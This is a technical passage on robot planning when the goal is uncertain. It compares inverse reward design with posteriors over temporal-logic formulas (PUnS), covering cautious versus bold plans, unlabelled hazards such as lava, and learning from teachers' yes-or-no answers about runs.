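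Small changes in the intervals can greatly change the success probability that the robot can guarantee. In one example, it can guarantee only 0.5, because the adversary may set the chance of leaving one state to 0 and trap the robot there. If that chance had to be above 0, however slightly, the robot would eventually escape and succeed with probability 1.

Weininger and colleagues also prove that the adversary gains nothing by changing the probabilities during the run instead of fixing them beforehand. Their probability intervals are independent, so an adversary who chooses once can already select the worst probabilities in every state. In the fair-coin example, by contrast, an adversary who could change the formula lowered the worst case from 0.5 to 0. Choosing one formula determines the verdict at every final state, and the formula that is worst at one final state may be satisfied at another.

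Wongpiromsarn and Frazzoli (2012), in *Control of Probabilistic Systems under Dynamic, Partially Known Environments*, consider a car that has to reach the end of a road without hitting a pedestrian. The car has two models of the pedestrian, one who means to cross and one who doesn't. It can maximize either its expected probability of success, given its belief about the two models, or its worst-case probability. The worst-case version assumes that the environment can switch between models during the run. This assumption is reasonable for a pedestrian, who may decide to cross after all, but less so for an instruction already given.

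A model can also be uncertain because it simplifies a continuous system. Haesaert and Soudjani (2018), in *Robust Dynamic Programming for Temporal Logic Control of Stochastic Systems*, plan on a simpler model and allow for errors in the system's outputs and in its transition probabilities. For a known co-safe formula, their method gives a policy and a lower bound on the probability that the real system satisfies the formula. The method also works for tasks without a deadline, which earlier versions could not handle in practice because the error in the transition probabilities accumulated over time.

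The 2026 work on Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning with temporal-logic specifications uses a belief about the environment instead of an adversary. As a Bayes-adaptive agent acts, it sees how often its actions succeed and updates its belief, so a good policy may try an action partly to learn from it. In PUnS planning, nothing that happens during the run is evidence about the formula. A robot that steps onto b learns whether its motors work, but unless someone reacts, it doesn't learn whether it was supposed to go there. The planner can therefore keep the posterior fixed, which allows the linear program to treat each candidate formula as a fixed reward on the product. If a person might object during the run, the state would also have to include the posterior.

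## What caution makes the agent do, in familiar and unfamiliar situations

A cautious robot that is uncertain about its reward usually does less than a bold one. If it is instead uncertain about which temporal-logic formula describes its goal, it may do less when the candidate formulas differ over what to avoid, and more when they differ over what to achieve.

### Doing less

When Liampas plotted the routes of two risk-averse planners, both kept the robot near its starting cell, because the sampled rewards varied widely over the rest of the grid and the expected gain from going there was too small to make up for that variance. He calls this "blindness to success". While the posterior was wide, the cautious routes earned much less true reward than the best possible ones. The gap closed abruptly at about the time when a planner using the average reward also became optimal, and by then the robot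 no longer needed to be cautious. Liampas also points out that with a large enough penalty on variance, a robot might prefer a harmful action with a certain reward to a useful one with an uncertain reward.

IRD's robot stays put in the same way if its starting state has zero reward under every candidate reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that it avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones. Suppose a new object is worth either −10 or +100, with equal probability. Its average value is +45, but under the worst-case rule the robot compares −10 with the 0 it gets for leaving the object alone. It therefore leaves the object alone, and would do so even if the +100 were a million.

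### Doing more

If every candidate formula is co-safe, a robot that stays at the start fails all of them, unless the start satisfies one. In the two-place example without φ3, the remaining probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1, are 0.625 for φ1 = F a and 0.375 for φ2 = F a ∧ F b. Plan A satisfies only φ1 and plan AB satisfies both, so AB scores higher on expected satisfaction, CVaR and the worst case. The cautious robot therefore visits b in case the person wanted it to, while a robot that plans with only the most likely formula has no reason to go there.

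Going to b after a can't spoil anything here, because a run that has satisfied a co-safe formula satisfies it for good. A verdict also takes no account of effort. If φ2 had a probability of 0.001 and b were a day's journey away, expected satisfaction would still send the robot there. (The discount factor in PUnS training does discourage long journeys, though nobody sets it with that purpose in mind.)

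The extra work can still be a nuisance. According to *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, a policy that tries to satisfy many candidates may over-constrain the task. In the paper's example, a robot must put out a bowl and never the fork, and there is a 0.3 probability that a plate has to come before the bowl. The cautious robot always places the plate first. A person who wanted only the bowl also gets a plate, and the robot is stuck whenever there is no clean plate. The same tendency made the dinner-table robot vary its order less.

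Extra work does not always help, even when the formulas are co-safe. For example, ¬b U a is co-safe, but it fails as soon as the robot visits b before a. If one candidate formula requires a before b and another requires b before a, no run satisfies both.

Safe formulas favour inaction, as uncertain rewards do. A robot that stays at a permitted starting point satisfies all of them, and moving can only risk violating one. If ten candidates each forbid a different room, the cautious robot keeps out of all ten, although at most one candidate describes the task exactly. PUnS accepts formulas with a safe part and a co-safe part, so its robot completes everything that any candidate requires and avoids everything that any candidate forbids, as long as nothing is both required and forbidden.

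### When the extra visit may be a violation

When φ3 = F a ∧ G ¬b (eventually visit a and never visit b) is back in the posterior, they do overlap. A robot that maximizes expected satisfaction still goes to b, because the person is more likely to want b visited than never visited.

Going to b is the riskier choice if a trespass is bad enough compared with an omission, or if people can correct the robot. The robot can still go to b if someone complains that it was left out, but it cannot undo a wrong visit. Suppose a person who wanted b visited would notice the omission and say so with probability q. Plan A then succeeds with probability 0.7 + 0.3q, which exceeds plan AB's 0.8 when q is above one third. Waiting at a is therefore better even with a rather inattentive supervisor.

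Such conflicts should be rare in familiar surroundings, because the robot learned the candidate formulas from demonstrations. If a demonstration satisfies a set of formulas, a robot that can reproduce it can satisfy them all too. In an unchanged environment, φ2 and φ3 cannot both fit a complete demonstration, since the demonstrator either visited b or didn't. Both can remain likely if the evidence comes from two people who disagree, or if demonstrators make mistakes.

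New situations can also bring possible rules into conflict. In Shah and colleagues' template, a subtask is compulsory only when the situation requires it. If no demonstrated situation required visiting b, the demonstrations fit both a rule to visit b when required and a rule never to enter b. These rules conflict the first time a situation requires visiting b.

A blocked route can have a similar effect. Suppose the posterior gives 0.3 to F a and 0.7 to F a ∧ G ¬b, and in a new building the only way to a leads through b. Staying at the start fails both formulas and scores −1. Going through b satisfies only the first and scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. A robot that maximizes expected satisfaction therefore goes through b, although b is probably forbidden, because failing to reach a counts as no better than entering b.

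The compiled MDP gives the opposite result if the robot can wait indefinitely. Waiting earns 0, since nothing is decided yet, and going through b still earns −0.4. In general, the robot leaves home only if it can satisfy formulas with a total probability above one half. This amounts to using the starting state as the reference point, as one version of IRD does, and it produces the same reluctance to act. A deadline for unfinished tasks would remove the reluctance, but it would also make this robot go through b.

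### What satisfying every candidate guarantees

If a run satisfies every candidate formula and the true formula is one of them, the run succeeds. This holds regardless of the probabilities assigned to the candidates, so errors in the prior or the likelihood do no harm unless they exclude the true formula. In a random environment, the probability that a run satisfies every candidate is a lower bound on the probability that it succeeds. The guarantee also requires that the robot can satisfy all the candidates together in its environment and that it reads the propositions correctly.

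The first requirement held in the dinner-table task. *Interactive Robot Training for Temporal Tasks* (Shah and Shah, 2018) reports that the true formula was among the five most likely after 30 demonstrations and the most likely after all 71. The requirement is slightly stronger than necessary, because the true formula can be missing if the others together imply it. This is apparently why the robot that planned with only three formulas still succeeded.

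It can be hard to notice that the true formula is missing from the candidates. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a learner that narrows down a list of formulas by asking a teacher whether particular runs are acceptable. Without hints, its thorough version always found a formula equivalent to the true one. When a wrong hint restricted the search to the wrong kind of formula, it found an equivalent formula in only 74 of 100 trials with unrestricted runs and 43 of 80 in simulated environments. In the other trials, the formula it returned still agreed with every answer the teacher had given.

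Rewards allow a similar guarantee under a looser condition. If the true weights are a weighted average of the sampled ones, a trajectory's true score is the same average of its sampled scores, so it can't fall below the lowest of them. Formulas can't be averaged this way. However, satisfying the true formula means the task is done, while a lower bound of −40 on the score doesn't show whether it is.

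The last requirement, correct reading of the propositions, matters because all the candidates share one labelling function. If a camera error makes the bowl appear to be in place when it isn't, every formula about the bowl is evaluated using the same mistake, so comparing the formulas won't reveal it. Missing information can be less dangerous. Shah and colleagues mention that when one of the dinner-table objects was hidden, the robot placed the others and then waited until it could see the hidden one.

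### Lava without a proposition

IRD is best known for making a robot cautious around things that were absent from training. In Lavaland, it made the robot cautious around lava even without a lava detector, because a weight on a raw sensor reading effectively applies to everything that produces that reading.

A formula posterior has no such protection if the list of propositions doesn't include one for lava. Suppose the robot's only propositions are "at a" and "at b". Both are false on lava, just as they are on bare floor, so two routes of the same length, one across lava and one across floor, produce the same trace. The truth of an LTL formula depends only on the trace, so both routes satisfy the same candidate formulas. In the template of Shah and colleagues, which has no "next" operator, the routes don't even need to be equally long. The routes tie on expected satisfaction, CVaR, the worst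 case and the largest regret, and a planner that breaks ties by distance will take the lava route if it is shorter.

What the robot can represent matters more than whether its goals are rewards or formulas. An IRD robot whose only features are indicators for grass, dirt and target would have the same problem. If all three are zero on lava, every candidate reward function gives lava cells zero reward, so none penalizes them. Using a fixed list of propositions is most like the version of Lavaland where IRD had the most trouble, in which a classifier had to assign lava to one of three known terrains.

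If the engineer does include "on lava" in the list, but no demonstration took place near lava, the result depends heavily on the likelihood. Under the clause-counting rule, each demonstration that never touches lava doubles the odds in favour of G ¬lava. The prior odds are 4 to 1, because the template includes each possible global clause with probability 0.8, and five such demonstrations raise them to 128 to 1. The rule counts these demonstrations as evidence even though the demonstrators never had the opportunity to touch lava.

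The likelihood based on random actions avoids this mistake. In an environment without lava, random actions satisfy F a and F a ∧ G ¬lava equally often, so the demonstrations don't favour either formula. The odds between the two stay at their prior value, just as IRD leaves the weight on lava at its prior.

Either posterior is enough for planning if the robot has a way around the lava. Avoiding lava satisfies both formulas, so the detour is worthwhile even if the prohibition has a probability of only 0.01, and the planner needs no special rule for caution. By contrast, a planner that maximizes average reward would ignore a lava weight centred on zero. The formula posterior is one-sided here because the engineer listed lava as a possible hazard and never as a possible goal. If she had listed a pot of gold among the possible subtasks, the robot might go out of its way to fetch it, which IRD's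 robot would not do.

### Repairs, and what they cost

One repair is to add a proposition u for "unlabelled", true wherever none of the others holds, and to give some probability to versions of the candidates that include G ¬u. This doesn't work in the two-place example, because the start is unlabelled too, so G ¬u is violated at the first step. The engineer would first have to label all ordinary ground, so that u holds only in unfamiliar places.

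That requires a detector that recognizes unfamiliar cells from raw readings. Suppose it flags 1% of ordinary cells by mistake. A route of 100 ordinary cells then has about a 63% chance of containing at least one false alarm. The robot can often go around the flagged cell, but in a narrow corridor it may have to cross it. Crossing it permanently violates G ¬u, so the candidates that contain this formula no longer give the robot any reason to avoid real lava further on. Adding a penalty for each unfamiliar cell the robot enters would fix this, but it would also reintroduce a reward.

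The repair would also keep the robot away from unfamiliar things that people want it to use. An engineer could balance this by adding a candidate with F u, which sends the robot to investigate the unknown. But that candidate conflicts with G ¬u, just as φ2 conflicts with φ3. The planner would then need some basis for treating unknown things as more often forbidden than required.

Reserving 5% of the probability for "none of these formulas", without specifying which runs this remainder would accept, lowers every plan's score equally and leaves their order unchanged. A stricter option is to confine the robot to states visited in the demonstrations. It would then avoid lava, but also every new route and every new way of doing the task.

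IRD has a similar weakness when the true reward is not a linear function of its features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of terrain encoded as red, green and blue values, where probably no weighted sum of the three represents the true reward well. In a simpler case, a single sensor might measure brightness as 0 for a hole, 0.5 for dirt and 1 for lava. Any reward linear in brightness changes by the same amount from hole to dirt as from dirt to lava. If training establishes that dirt is better than a hole, every remaining candidate reward rates lava above dirt. Because the candidates agree, as they do about lava without a proposition, the worst-case rule does not make the agent avoid lava.

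### Asking about one run

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the key to using their posterior. A robot that can ask questions has less need to be timid or do unnecessary work.

*Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* combines demonstrations with such questions. After a few demonstrations, the robot performs the task in a way it is unsure about, and the teacher says whether the result is acceptable. To choose this run, the program finds the final state of the PUnS automaton whose expected-satisfaction score is closest to 0, which means its chance of acceptance is closest to one half. It then assigns a reward of +1 to that final state, 0 to the states on the way and −1 to all others, and plans in the usual product MDP. In the bowl example, the robot puts out the bowl without the plate.

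In the two-place example, plan A scores 0.4 and AB scores 0.6, so the robot would demonstrate A. If the teacher accepts, φ2 is wrong and A satisfies both remaining formulas. If she rejects it, only φ2 remains and the robot knows to visit both places. Either answer settles the conflict, which no planning rule could do. However, to ask the question, the robot has to perform a run that may well be wrong. That hardly matters with cutlery, but with lava the robot would have to ask through a simulation or a description.

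The simulated tests used up to five places to visit and five to avoid, with 200 trials for each number of questions from one to six. Each trial began with two demonstrations. The robot then asked its chosen questions, asked about random runs, or received an equal number of further demonstrations. The chosen questions gave the posterior closest to the true formula, measured by the share of clauses they had in common, and the advantage grew with the number of runs. Extra demonstrations left the robot about as certain as the chosen questions did, but of less accurate formulas, possibly because repeated identical demonstrations make a habit look like a rule. Shah and Shah also tried questions based only on changes to the most likely formula, which left the robot less certain than questions chosen from the whole posterior.

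In the user study, 27 people (15 in person and 12 by remote control) taught a robot to arrange up to five dining objects. Each gave two demonstrations and answered three questions, and then the robot performed the task three times. None of these 81 runs produced a wrong table setting. This is encouraging, but a failure rate of a few per cent could still give the same result. The most likely formula was correct for only 16 of the 27 participants. The robot still succeeded for the other 11, presumably because it planned with the whole posterior.

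### Why a yes or no says more about formulas

Every finished run either satisfies or violates a given formula. If the teacher's judgement is reliable, an acceptable run rules out every formula it violates, and an unacceptable run rules out every formula it satisfies. Roy and Huang delete these formulas. The interactive training method instead reduces their likelihood to a small number ε, so overwhelming later evidence could in principle make them probable again.

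A reward function gives a run a score but doesn't set a pass mark. If a teacher rejects a run that scores 12 points, the candidate reward function could be wrong, or the teacher could have high standards. Methods for learning rewards therefore usually use comparisons, though even those are seldom decisive. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, assume that people choose the better of several reward functions with a probability that grows exponentially with its advantage. The parameter β is 0.5 in their simulations. At that value, if one candidate scores the first option a point higher and another scores the second a point higher, choosing the first changes the odds between the candidates by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65. It would take ten such answers to reach odds of 100 to 1.

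Some of this contrast arises because the interactive training study assumes that the teacher's assessments are always correct. If teachers were wrong one time in ten, a single label would multiply the odds of a formula it supports over one it contradicts by 9. A learner that deletes every formula a label contradicts would delete the true one after the teacher's first mistake.

### Questions about rewards and questions about runs

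Active IRD replaces the single proxy reward with a series of small choices. Mindermann and colleagues illustrate it with Alice, who is training an assistant to book flights. Her proxy leads the assistant to the 7-dollar nonstop flight she likes best, but gives no information about how much she minds flying overnight. The program then offers her two reward functions that both ignore stops. One leads to a 6-dollar overnight flight and the other to an 8-dollar daytime flight. Neither is the best flight available, but her choice gives information about how much she minds flying overnight. In simulation, randomly chosen small questions led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary IRD after as few as five questions, and actively chosen questions did better still.

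More answers don't help if the true reward is outside the family of rewards the program considers. When Mindermann and colleagues simulated a true reward with hundreds of interaction terms but let the program consider only linear rewards, the posterior became narrow and the behaviour remained poor. A robot in this position would stop being cautious because it was confident, and it couldn't tell from the narrow posterior that every candidate was wrong. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that asking also can't reveal the weight of a feature that never appears in the training environment.

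Liampas addresses this last problem by asking again in the environments where the robot is deployed, and by planning cautiously in the meantime. When each new batch of environments introduced new features, the average-reward and cautious planners both reached the best performance after about 40 simulated answers, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the start. While the robot was still very uncertain, the cautious planner's reward had almost half the variance of the average-reward planner's.

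Roy and Huang's learner needs few answers even when it starts with millions of formulas. It repeatedly finds a run that satisfies either its current hypothesis or a rival, but not both, and asks the teacher to label it. Either label eliminates at least one of the two formulas, usually along with many others. In tests with 36 target formulas, the learner started with ten labelled runs and needed on average only 6.2 more when any sequence of events was allowed. Repeatedly halving four million candidates would leave one after about 22 answers. The largest targets had about that many candidates, and the learner needed 20.9 labels in all to find them. The teacher was a program that made no mistakes, and the method assumed that the size of the target formula was known to within one symbol.

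Random testing is a poor substitute for such questions. In simulated environments, a version of the learner that compared its hypothesis with only three alternatives at a time stopped with a wrong formula in 135 trials. Sixty random test runs exposed the error in only 3 of those trials.

If the learner may ask only about runs that can occur in the current environment, it cannot tell some formulas apart, and it discards all but one of them without asking. In a simulated taxi task, for example, "eventually deliver the passenger" and "eventually pick up the passenger and then deliver" agree on every possible run, because delivery requires a pickup. Discarding one of them is harmless as long as the robot stays in that environment. A cautious planner for new environments should keep all such formulas, because they may disagree there, just as a reward that penalizes lava and one that ignores it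 disagree once lava appears.

Asking questions does not solve the problem of lava without a proposition either. A distinguishing question needs two candidates that give different verdicts on some run, and no two candidates differ over lava if none can mention it. Roy and Huang's teacher can also answer open questions, such as whether anything happens that should not, and a person watching the robot cross lava would presumably say yes. But the method has to translate her explanation into a formula over the existing propositions, so someone would first have to add a proposition for lava.
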